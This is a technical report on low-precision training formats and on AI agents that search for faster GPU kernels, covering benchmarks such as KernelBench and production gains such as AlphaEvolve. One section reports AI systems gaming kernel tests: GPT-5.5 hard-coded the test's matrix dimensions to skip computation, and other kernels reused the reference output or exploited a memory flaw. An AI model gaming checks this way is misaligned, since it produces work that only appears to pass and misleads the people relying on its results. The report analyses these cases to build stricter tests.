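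This estimate depends heavily on the assumed unavoidable loss, and it may be too pessimistic. Benchmark scores in NVIDIA's tests barely moved, although they are noisy enough to hide a difference of this size. Developers can close much of the gap by finishing training in higher precision. The Dory team trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and the last 1.5 trillion in BF16, which gave up the speedup for a quarter of the run. Even so, effective compute rises by less than the raw speedup, and a method twice as fast with a 2% gap may be worse than one 1.4 times as fast with a gap below 1%.

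### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models in 3 to 16 bits to measure this trade-off. They found that using fewer bits affects the loss much as having fewer parameters does. A model with N parameters trained in P bits behaves as if it had

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,(1 - e^{-P/\gamma})^3$$

parameters, where γ is a fitted constant. The cube is there because rounding the weights, the data flowing through the model and the attention values each reduces the effective number.

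A γ of about 4 reproduces the main results of Kumar and colleagues. A 16-bit model then has 95% as many effective parameters as actual ones, an 8-bit model has 65%, and a 4-bit model has 25%. If the compute needed for arithmetic is proportional to the number of bits, 8-bit training gives 1.37 times as many effective parameters per unit of compute as 16-bit training, but 4-bit training gives only 1.07 times as many. Kumar and colleagues therefore put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

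Later work has kept the form of this law but revised the numbers. *QuEST* (2025) uses a better training method and finds the best trade-off at around 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) applies a similar formula to models with even fewer bits per weight. NVIDIA's results suggest that 4-bit training degrades models less than the 2024 fit implied, since a model with a quarter of the effective parameters would normally have a gap well above 1.5%. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to simpler integer formats and expected the constants to change with the method.

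They also studied models that developers train in 16 bits and quantize, or round to fewer bits, afterwards. The added loss was

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma_{\text{post}}}$$

where D is the number of training tokens and the other constants are fitted. The damage therefore grows with the amount of training data and shrinks with model size. A possible reason is that a heavily trained model packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. Past some point, additional training data would make the quantized model worse.

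Developers often train small models far beyond the usual optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, because small models cost less to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. The largest models in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, and *QuEST* and *1-Bit Wonder* concern rounding during training, so these papers don't show whether large models degrade in the same way. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in low precision degrade less when quantized, which is another reason to train in the format used for inference.

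### Quantized inference

Quantizing a finished model takes much less compute than training in low precision, and a developer can compare the quantized model directly with the original. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports scores for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models in BF16 and NVFP4. With NVFP4, the Super model's score fell from 51.8% to 51.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of finding items on a screen. In another set of tests, SWE-Bench Verified was unchanged at 52.2%, while Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, fell from 24.4% to 22.1%. Some scores rose, so part of the variation is noise.

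Quantization can also change how many tokens a model generates. On ScreenSpot Pro, the NVFP4 version used 324 tokens per task instead of 236, an increase of 37%. If each token took half as long to generate, the speedup per task would be about 1.5x instead of 2x. In most of the other tests, the token count rose or fell by less than 10%.

These results required more than mapping the largest number in each block to 6. According to NVIDIA, that method left an accuracy gap in the earlier Nemotron 3 Super, because an outlier can make the other numbers in its block round to zero. NVIDIA sells the chips that benefit from NVFP4, and the published results are for models that its own engineers prepared.

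Reinforcement learning can also use low precision to generate rollouts. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that training in NVFP4 on rollouts generated in FP8 came within 2% of the performance of an all-BF16 setup. The method had to correct for the mismatch between the model that generates the rollouts and the one that learns from them.

### Why part of the gain needs new chips

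Going from BF16 to FP4 halves the number of bits twice, and a third halving would leave 2 bits, enough for only four values. Blackwell's matrix units support no format below 4 bits, so a 2-bit model would save memory but could not multiply any faster. Further gains at 4 bits may also depend on hardware support. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* proposes a scale format with a wider range that would let engineers drop some of the safeguards, but Blackwell doesn't support it, so the paper's speedup measurements use ordinary NVFP4.

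Older chips get only part of the benefit. NVIDIA notes that the NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3 Ultra also runs on Hopper, the H100's generation, and on the older Ampere. These chips have no FP4 matrix units, so they must convert the weights to a wider format before multiplying. The smaller weights can still speed up decoding when a chip serves only a few users at once, but they don't speed up pretraining or prefill. A company that already trains in FP8 on H100s has no faster floating-point format to switch to.

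Recent chips have added more 4-bit than 8-bit throughput. According to NVIDIA, the GB300 has 1.5 times the peak NVFP4 throughput of earlier Blackwell chips. Wccftech attributes a speedup of up to 60% over the GB200 to this extra capacity. An estimate of hardware progress that uses each chip's peak throughput at its lowest precision already includes these gains, so counting them again as software progress would overstate the growth of effective compute.

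## How AI systems search for faster kernels

AI systems find faster kernels mostly by trial and error. An engineer supplies a slow but correct reference program, often written in PyTorch, and a set of test inputs. A language model writes a kernel to replace it. Other software compiles the kernel, runs it on the test inputs, compares its output with the reference program's and measures the running time. The model receives the results, including any error messages, and writes a new version. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) repeated this cycle 40 times for each task.

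Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In BF16 arithmetic, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so the tests accept any output within a chosen tolerance.

Kernel writing suits AI because software can score every attempt without human judgement, and a trial takes little time or compute. The reference programs in *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran for 1 to 100 milliseconds, so even a hundred timed runs took at most ten seconds. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports that optimizing one kernel took about $5 in model fees and less than two hours on four GPUs, or under 8 GPU-hours. A long test of a number format takes about 3,000 GPU-hours. A shortage of chips would therefore slow kernel search much less than research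 that requires training models.

Unattended searches need time limits. In *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), one generated kernel went into an infinite loop and blocked part of the test system for 14 hours.

### Evolving a population of kernels

A model that always revises its latest kernel can get stuck with an early design choice. Evolutionary search avoids this by keeping many kernels at once. In Kernel-Smith, the model proposes each new kernel from a prompt that includes some of the fastest kernels so far and some that differ from them. *Kernel Foundry* (2026) divides the kernels into "islands" that evolve separately, with one for fusion, say, and another for memory access. When an island stops improving, the software may copy in the best kernels from the others.

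### Training the model on kernel tasks

Reinforcement learning improves the model that writes the kernels. Dai and colleagues trained a ByteDance model on 6,000 tasks, including combinations of up to five PyTorch operations. An incorrect kernel earned a reward of −1 and a correct one earned 1. The reward rose to 2 if the kernel was more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it was also more than 5% faster than torch.compile.

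These fixed steps worked better than rewarding the speedup itself, which favours tasks where large speedups are easy. The trained model's correct kernels ran on average 2.11 times as fast as torch.compile's with the fixed steps, and 1.25 times as fast with the speedup as the reward. Before training, the figure was 0.69. All three figures come from KernelBench, a separate set of 250 PyTorch programs that researchers use to test AI-written kernels. However, torch.compile is a weaker baseline than an expert's handwritten kernel.

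At first, training collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues think this happened because code in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, makes up less than 0.01% of pretraining text. They fixed the problem by first training the model on its own successful attempts.

Du and colleagues combined training with evolutionary search. They ran searches with an existing model, selected the revisions that brought the largest gains, and trained their own model to make similar ones. Training on every revision worked poorly because prompts later in a search already contained better kernels, which the model learned to copy.

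### Diagnosing the bottleneck

PyTorch's *KernelAgent* starts each round with a profiler, because running time alone doesn't show why a kernel is slow. The profiler measures how heavily the kernel uses the chip's memory and arithmetic units and what its threads are waiting for. One AI agent (a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own) identifies the bottleneck, and another suggests fixes. Several more try different fixes in parallel, and the system records what worked to use in the next round.

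PyTorch's example multiplies a matrix with 2,048 rows and about a million columns by a vector on an H100. The first correct kernel took 9.52 milliseconds. According to the profiler, each group of threads used so many registers, the chip's fastest storage, that only a few groups could run at once, and those few requested too little data to keep the memory busy. Three rounds of changes cut the time to 4.03 milliseconds. The agents then switched to a simpler design, with one row per group, that ran in 1.95 milliseconds. The same language model working alone, without the profiler, did not come up with that design and got no lower than 3.20 milliseconds.

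The final kernel was 4.9 times as fast as the first, but only 7% faster than torch.compile, which took 2.09 milliseconds. The matrix occupies 4.3 gigabytes, which an H100 with the usual 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth could read in 1.28 milliseconds. Unless the test machine had slower memory, a better kernel could run about 1.5 times as fast as the final one.

### Improving the compiler as well

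Compilers and tests often give unhelpful feedback too. If one group of threads reads a buffer before another has filled it, the kernel may crash or hang without showing why. In *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents write kernels in a special language that states which threads fill each buffer and which wait for it. A checker can find many such mistakes before the kernel runs and point to the code responsible. The system also estimates each kernel's speed, so it can discard poor candidates without using GPU time. When a failure keeps recurring, agents add a check to the compiler or a feature to the language, and people approve the changes.

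To test the approach, Ye and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a clustering kernel for a B200 from scratch. After 80 million tokens, the median kernel written in the new language ran at 1.14 times the speed of an already tuned kernel, compared with 0.93 times when the model wrote CUDA directly. Each condition had only three runs, and the ranges overlapped (1.04 to 1.21 with the new language, 0.85 to 1.15 with CUDA). The result still suggests that better tools can improve the search without a better model, and the tools can be reused for later kernels.

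### AVO's week on attention

NVIDIA tried a more autonomous approach on one of the most heavily optimized kernels in AI, the forward pass of attention, for the B200. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that could rewrite any part of the kernel, down to individual low-level instructions. The agent chose which earlier versions to study, what to change and when to run the tests. It started with NVIDIA's hardware manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4, the experts' solution to the same problem.

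Each kernel's score was its throughput on four text lengths, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, with and without causal attention, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones. A kernel with incorrect output scored zero. The system saved a new version only if it was correct and at least as fast as the best so far. When progress stalled for a long time, a supervisor program suggested new directions.

In seven days without human help, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The fastest reached 1,668 teraFLOP/s, about 74% of the B200's 16-bit peak. FlashAttention-4's best published figure is 71%.

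One of the largest gains came from a change to the online softmax, which rescales its running output when it finds a new maximum. The agent's nineteenth version checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not. But the check made threads wait for one another, which took more time than skipping the arithmetic saved. The next version always rescaled, multiplying by 1 when the maximum had not changed. This made non-causal attention 8.1% faster and causal attention 1.6% faster.

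The agent had copied FlashAttention-4's allocation of registers among groups of threads, but the profiler showed that the threads that did the rescaling had too few and were storing values in slower memory. The threads that calculated the softmax had more registers than they needed. Moving a few of those registers to the rescaling threads made non-causal attention another 2.1% faster.

The same agent then adapted the kernel to grouped-query attention in about 30 minutes. The calculation is the same apart from the shared keys and values, so most of the design carried over.

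| Test | Gain over cuDNN | Gain over FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, causal, lengths used in the search | 0.4 to 3.5% | 5.0 to 10.5% |
| Grouped-query attention, causal | up to 7.0% | up to 9.3% |
| Standard attention, average of 80 shapes | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Grouped-query attention, average of 80 shapes | 7.1% | 2.5% |

The 80 shapes combine eight text lengths with five batch sizes, with and without causal attention, and the agent had not tuned the kernel for most of them. In the standard form, the kernel was faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74 of the 80. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, but the 3% average is a better guide to its value than the often-quoted 10%.

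AVO gained more where experts had done less tuning. On Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, its kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library's. But in a search of about 11 hours on the compressed form of attention that DeepSeek uses, its prefill kernel was faster than the reference on only 10.5% of the test workloads.

### Tests that miss errors

A kernel can match the reference program on every test input and still be wrong. *Racer* (2026) reports 82 bugs in a check of 2,408 kernels from 41 production-quality libraries, even though nearly all kernels today come with such tests. Some kernels read uninitialized memory, which often happened to contain zeros during testing. In six cases, the error fell within the tests' tolerance.

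A fixed tolerance is particularly unreliable for small outputs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) gives the example of a softmax over 393,216 numbers, whose correct outputs are all about 0.0000025. The test's tolerance in 16-bit arithmetic was 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. Two AI-written kernels passed without performing the calculation.

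Even a strict test can miss errors if it uses too few inputs. In summer 2026, the programming community GPU MODE held a contest for QR factorization, a standard matrix calculation, and some participants used coding agents. The winning kernel ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, which used NVIDIA's routine. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko et al., 2026) then tested the top five entries on 1,050 new cases from the contest's input generator. The baseline passed every case, but the winner failed 155 and the other four entries each failed between 3 and 357.

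Such errors could cancel out the benefit of a faster kernel in a long training run. One of the two divergences in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra run came from a speed optimization that added up gradients too coarsely.

### Misleading timings

The measured running time of the same kernel varies from one run to the next, so a search that keeps the fastest result will tend to favor kernels with lucky measurements. Suppose an AI system writes 100 equally fast kernels, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. The kernel with the fastest measurement will look about 2.5% faster than it is, which is larger than several of the gains in AVO's search.

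Du and colleagues reduced the variation in timings to within 1% by running each kernel a few times before timing it, averaging many measurements, and discarding outliers. Very short kernels are harder to time. For one small normalization kernel in *KernelBrain* (2026), the slowest 1% of runs took at least 25% longer than the median.

Repeated measurements don't help if the test conditions are unrealistic. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel for image processing that was much faster than the original when tested alone but slowed the full model. The test had loaded the kernel's input from main memory each time. In the model, the previous layer had just produced that input, so it was still in the chip's faster cache, and the new kernel's way of reading memory no longer helped. Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a kernel only after timing it inside the model.

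### Kernels that fit only the test inputs

Tuning a kernel for one input shape can make it slow or incorrect on others. Some kernels in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had the test's dimensions hard-coded. Four of the five QR entries detected the kinds of matrices that the contest's generator produced and ran special code for them. A kernel can also suit only one phase of inference. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an attention kernel that speeds up prefill but not decode.

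Ye and colleagues handle other shapes in a separate stage. Agents first tune kernels for individual shapes, then group them into a family with a dispatcher, code that picks the right kernel for each input. They test the family on shapes not used in tuning. Three families built this way ran 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as the existing code on average, across 434 shapes in total.

### When tuning is not enough

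Models often make small changes to a design that needs replacing. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, asking a model to optimize 11 working kernels produced no overall speedup. The model returned one kernel unchanged even though it was 67 times slower than the baseline.

Giving an agent more information may not solve this problem. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent with Claude Opus 4.8 and gave it profiler reports, documentation, hints from expert libraries and notes on earlier attempts. They asked it to match FlashAttention-3 without using NVIDIA's kernel libraries. After 62 hours and $660 in model fees, its best kernel was half as fast as FlashAttention-3.

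A second agent received much less prepared material, but a person occasionally asked it short questions, such as whether a claimed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. The person supplied no code. On the same machine and tests, the agent reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. According to Oliaro and colleagues, every large gain followed a question that made the agent doubt a supposed limit or look for the problem in a different part of the system.

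The comparison covers one task and two agents built by the same team, so it can't show how often human questions are necessary. But AVO's results also suggest that questioning an agent helps, and that software can do some of it. In a 24-hour search, the full system produced a decode kernel that ran in 18.4 microseconds, compared with 34.6 without the supervisor program and 18.8 without the manuals and expert source code.

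## How AI-written kernels score in tests

Published tests of AI-written code report average speedups from below 1, meaning the new code was slower than the old, to more than 50. Better models account for part of this range. Much of the rest comes from differences in the baseline (the code the new version is compared with), the number of attempts each model gets, and how strictly the test checks the output.

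### The first results

*KernelBench* (2025), the set of 250 PyTorch programs mentioned earlier, became the starting point for many later tests. It contains 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations that a kernel can fuse, and 50 complete models, mostly of older types. In the first trials, each language model saw one worked example and then wrote one kernel per program, with no chance to fix mistakes. On average, the models beat PyTorch's default "eager" mode on fewer than 20% of the programs. Eager mode launches a separate ready-made kernel for each operation.

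In February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, showed in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* that the one-attempt rule explained much of the low score. METR used most of the same programs on an H100, removing 45 flawed ones, such as those whose output hardly depended on the input, and adding 14 based on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. METR's agent made up to 300 attempts at each program, often building on an earlier success.

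With this agent, the best kernels from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave an average speedup of 1.81, compared with 1.05 for the best kernels from the original trials. The newer o3-mini reached 1.81 by itself, and the best kernels from all the models together averaged 2.01.

METR spent up to $35 per agent, whereas the original trials cost less than $1 per program. It calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini first would save money if the program ran for more than 27 hours on an H100.

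METR's average speedup could not fall below 1, because METR counted the original program whenever all the attempts were slower. Suppose a model makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two speedups multiplied together, is 1. Under METR's rule, the slower program counts as 1 and the mean rises to 1.41. The rule makes sense because nobody has to use a slow kernel, but it raises METR's results relative to tests that count slowdowns.

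METR did not conclude that agents could replace kernel engineers. The test programs were plain, unoptimized PyTorch, and the agents failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. METR estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model architecture.

### Speedups that came from flaws in the test

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer and claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside engineers soon found kernels that did not deliver the reported speedups. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the test's memory handling that let some kernels pass without a proper check of their output. The company's researchers later proposed stricter tests in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking,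 Verification, and Optimization*.

METR found a similar case when it inspected a suspiciously fast kernel. The kernel had allocated memory for its output, and PyTorch had probably given it the block where the reference program had just stored the correct answer. The kernel could then pass the test without calculating anything.

*KernelBench-Verified*, which researchers at Meta and Stanford published in July 2026 as a stricter version of the test, describes a shortcut that looks more deliberate. One task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input matrix had the exact dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The reported speedup was 374x. For matrices of any other size, the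 code ran a genuine ReLU kernel, so testing new shapes would not have exposed the shortcut.

A single result like this can distort an average. Among 100 programs, it would add 3.7 to the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is less sensitive but would still rise by 6%.

The stricter test also runs each kernel on inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. For 14% of the programs, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original check but failed one of the new ones. Some of these kernels contained ordinary mistakes. One calculated a variance with a formula that loses accuracy when the input values are large.

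Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat the baseline. Both flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four of them to be cheats. This suggests that testing on the new inputs had already caught most of the cheats.

### How much the baseline matters

The baseline made a larger difference to the average. KernelBench's programs use 32-bit numbers, and by default PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. Changing one setting moves this work to the Tensor Cores, which use a shortened format called TF32. This can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, with little loss of accuracy for neural networks.

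With this setting on for the baseline and the extra inputs added, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, still the highest of the seven models. Each model's average used its fastest correct kernel from five independent attempts at each program. For the fused chains, the new baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it only slightly more.

The 0.88 figure probably understates what the kernels could do. *KernelBench-Verified* acknowledges that the new baseline penalizes kernels that leave matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library. The researchers replaced the baseline's timing with one that used Tensor Cores but didn't change the AI-written kernels, so a kernel that called the library with the default setting would have run without Tensor Cores.

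In one example that supports this reading, GPT-5.5 fused the last four steps of a five-step program and left the first, a matrix multiplication, to the library. Its version ran at 0.21 times the speed of the TF32 baseline. The researchers estimate that the last four steps took only about 0.15 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds, so a poor fused kernel probably doesn't explain the fivefold slowdown. Running the matrix multiplication without Tensor Cores could easily cause a slowdown that large. In BF16, where both versions use Tensor Cores by default, the same optimization gave a speedup of 1.70.

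The researchers repeated the whole test in BF16, with these results for GPT-5.5:

| Programs | Average speedup, 32-bit with TF32 baseline | Average speedup, BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fused chains | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| Complete models | 0.92 | 1.12 |

The BF16 column is more relevant to large language models, which rarely use 32-bit matrix multiplication. It still makes the kernels look somewhat better than they are. The averages cover only programs for which GPT-5.5 wrote a correct kernel (84.5% of the fused chains in BF16). In addition, the baseline was eager PyTorch, while torch.compile would have fused many of the operations automatically.

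The test allowed no revisions, so neither column shows what the models could do with feedback. *AdaExplore* (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much revisions can add. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was tested on KernelBench's fused chains. With one attempt per program, it wrote a correct kernel 22% of the time, and the average speedup was 0.34. Taking the best of 50 independent attempts raised the average to 1.69.

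Their search system did better with the same number of attempts. It first listed common programming errors for the model to avoid, then alternated between small edits and complete redesigns. The average speedup was 2.63x after 50 attempts, 3.11x after 100 and 3.27x after 200, so the second hundred attempts raised it by only 5%. The baseline was again eager PyTorch, but on an older GPU.

### Starting from kernels that already work

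Large AI developers already use optimized kernels, so it is more useful to test whether an agent can improve on those. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on 196 tasks on AMD's MI300X data-centre GPU. The agents had up to an hour to compile, test and profile their code, and were told to write up to three successive versions. The table gives the highest average any agent reached on each kind of task. HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

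| Task | Number | Baseline | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a HIP kernel for a PyTorch program | 24 | Eager PyTorch | 6.89 | 4.64 |
| Speed up a HIP kernel | 24 | Kernels drafted with an AI model's help | 6.69 | 3.31 |
| Speed up a Triton kernel | 148 | Mostly kernels from vLLM | 2.13 | 1.31 |

The last row is the best guide to production code, because 118 of its 148 kernels come from the serving system vLLM. Its two averages differ so much because a few kernels sped up far more than the rest. If one kernel in ten becomes 12 times as fast and the other nine stay the same, the arithmetic mean speedup is 2.1 but the geometric mean is 1.28. No agent doubled the speed of more than about 10% of the Triton kernels.

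The HIP kernels in the second row were easier to improve, probably because they had never been used in production. Younesian and colleagues drafted them from PyTorch programs with a language model's help, then reviewed them by hand.

The finished kernels were also tested on input shapes that the agents had not seen. Among Triton kernels that had worked on these shapes before optimization, 91 to 99% still worked afterwards, depending on the agent. For HIP kernels written from scratch, the figure was 60 to 90%, because agents had often built the original test's dimensions into the code. In production, where batch sizes and text lengths vary, an engineer would have to fix these kernels or restrict them to the shapes that work.

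### Kernels that span several chips

All these tests used a single GPU, but large training runs also lose much of their time to communication between GPUs. *ParallelKernelBench*, from Together AI, tests kernels that handle this communication. Each of its 87 problems starts with a PyTorch program that uses NVIDIA's standard communication library. The model has to replace the program with a kernel that moves data directly between GPUs in the same machine.

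GPT-5.5 had the best results. With one attempt per problem, it solved 28 problems, and 22 of those solutions were faster than the original code. With three attempts, it solved 36 and beat the original code's speed on 27, or 31% of all the problems.

Feedback helped less than it had on single-GPU kernels. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro could compile, test and revise its code, it solved 35 problems instead of 24, and 26 of those solutions were faster than the original. Progress stopped after about 20 rounds. The model used the feedback to fix syntax errors and mismatched dimensions, but it still made mistakes in coordinating the GPUs. Some kernels compiled but combined data in the wrong order, and others deadlocked, with each GPU waiting for another.

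Even the successful kernels could often have been faster. One kernel, which combined a matrix multiplication with an exchange of results between GPUs, took 87.9 microseconds instead of 320.6, a 3.6x speedup, but the theoretical minimum was about 5 microseconds.

A few kernels were faster than any public code, including one for a step in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software that had no optimized public version. Agents may therefore be most useful for operations that experts have not yet optimized. These tests date from June 2026 and don't include the newest models. None of the problems involved links between machines.

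### Comparisons with experts

An agent's performance relative to experts depends heavily on the operation. AdaExplore also tested its system on three tasks from an inference benchmark, using a B200 GPU and 50 attempts per task. The expert kernels came from FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels, or from NVIDIA's matrix library.

| Operation | Speed relative to PyTorch | Speed relative to the expert kernel |
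|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 7.2 | 1.75 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Attention during decode | 18.2 | 0.15 |

The normalization kernel only had to read each row of numbers once, do all the arithmetic on the chip and write out the result. The attention kernel was 18 times as fast as PyTorch but 6.5 times slower than the expert version. It passed over the stored keys and values twice for each softmax, while the expert kernel used the online softmax described earlier and needed only one pass. The expert kernel also used Blackwell's special instructions and did part of its arithmetic in 8 bits, so the two attention kernels differed in precision as well as design.

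These results come from a small model with a small budget. AVO's attention kernel, which a stronger model took a week to write, was slightly faster than FlashAttention-4.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the only model with results here that was released since September 2026. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 26 tasks on B200 GPUs, covering operations such as attention, mixture-of-experts routing and quantization. The expert kernels came from projects such as vLLM and FlashAttention. Each agent had up to 350 turns per task, could compile and profile its code, and received timings for its submissions.

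The agents attempted every task twice, once with only the task description and once with an explanation of the experts' design. One task, for example, repeatedly updates a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers. The experts' code does most of the intermediate work on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and returns to the large one only twice. The explanation described this method but included none of the experts' code.

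The benchmark reports speed relative to the first correct kernel from Anthropic's Fable 5. On that scale, the PyTorch programs scored 0.056, the expert kernels scored 2.33, and the kernels GPT-6 Astra wrote without help scored 2.68. The table converts these scores into more familiar comparisons.

| Author of the kernels | Speed relative to PyTorch | Speed relative to experts | Relative to experts, with design explained |
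|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Experts | 42 | 1.00 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

GPT-6 Astra was the only model to beat the experts without help. Both GPT models solved all 26 tasks, but Astra's kernels were about twice as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The last two models in the table failed some tasks, and a fixed penalty for each failure lowers their figures.

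Astra's 15% lead over the experts may overstate its skill. Li and colleagues used one expert implementation for all the input shapes in a task, while the agents knew the shapes in advance and could write code specialized for each one. The expert kernels also came from well-known projects, so the models may have seen some of the code during training. Neither advantage explains Astra's lead over the other models, which worked under the same conditions.

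The design explanations helped every model. They brought Claude Opus 4.8 almost level with the experts and made Astra's kernels another 24% faster. Most of Astra's gain came from the description of the algorithm, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol also gained a lot from advice on low-level techniques. Agents can therefore still benefit from human design ideas, at least where experts have already found a good design.

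Model fees for Opus 4.8 came to about $24 per task without the explanations and $32 with them, which is low by the standards of kernel engineering.

Entries written entirely by AI agents won prizes in a kernel contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on engineering machine-learning systems. This also suggests that agents can now produce competitive kernels without human help. But the prizes depended on who else entered and how the organizers grouped the entries, so they don't show how much faster those kernels were than production code.

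### Why a 52-fold speedup does not carry over to a large training run

Anthropic tests its models on a complete training job by giving them a small program that trains a language model and asking them to make the program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

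The 52-fold speedup is end-to-end, so Amdahl's law doesn't reduce it further. It also shows rapid improvement in a skill that matters for AI research. But its size depends on how slow the original program was. If the amount and precision of the arithmetic stay the same, a 52-fold speedup is possible only when the original code runs at less than 2% of the hardware's peak.

Suppose an AI system can bring any training program to 52% of peak throughput. A program that starts at 1% becomes 52 times as fast, while one that starts at 40%, like a good pretraining run, becomes only 1.3 times as fast. The system is equally skilled in both cases, but engineers had already recovered most of the lost throughput in the second program.

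*D2K-BENCH* reports a similar contrast for real kernels. GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 48 times as fast as the PyTorch programs, but only 1.15 times as fast as the experts' kernels. If expert kernels accounted for half of a job's running time, replacing them with Astra's would speed up the whole job by about 7%.

A large run loses time to pipeline bubbles, hardware failures and communication between thousands of chips, all of which hardly matter on one machine. Engineers also have to check each change for errors that a short test could miss, which slows adoption.

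The large speedups are more relevant to code that nobody has tuned. Researchers often write an experiment in plain PyTorch, run it a few times and move on, because paying an engineer to optimize it would cost more than the compute saved. At $24 per kernel, optimizing such code can be worthwhile. A company's overall gain depends on how much of its compute runs untuned code, which none of these tests measure.

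## What AI-written optimizations have gained in production

Few companies have reported how much AI-written code improves performance in production. Google used it to cut Gemini training time by 1%, and Meta used it to raise the throughput of one advertising model by more than 60%. Most other figures come from benchmarks against production software. These are weaker evidence of gains in deployment, but they often come with more detail about the test conditions.

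### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google's gain came from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It runs an evolutionary search like those described earlier. An engineer marks the parts of a program that it may change and supplies a function that scores each version. Two Gemini 2.0 models propose the edits.

One task was to choose tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini on its TPUs. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the on-chip memory and the other operations fused into the kernel. An autotuner can find it by trial and error, but has to search again whenever a researcher changes the shapes, so Google's engineers had written a heuristic function that picks a tile size for any shape.

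AlphaEvolve rewrote this heuristic. The engineers collected shapes from real users of the kernel, let the agent minimize the running time on half of them, and tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new heuristic than with the experts' version, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Google has deployed the new heuristic. The agent changed how the kernel divides its work but not the mathematical operation, so there was little risk of a wrong result.

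Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much of the training time this kernel took. Making it 1.23 times as fast saves a fraction 1 − 1/1.23 of its own time, and that saving was 1% of the total:

$$f = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 5\%$$

Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%. This estimate is uncertain because Google rounded the 1%, and rounding alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 3 to 8%. The 23% is also an average that may not weight each shape by the time training spends on it.

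A 1% saving is still valuable at Google's scale. On 100,000 chips, it is equivalent to about 1,000 more. The search also took days, whereas Novikov and colleagues put the manual work at several months. (Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, puts it at weeks.)

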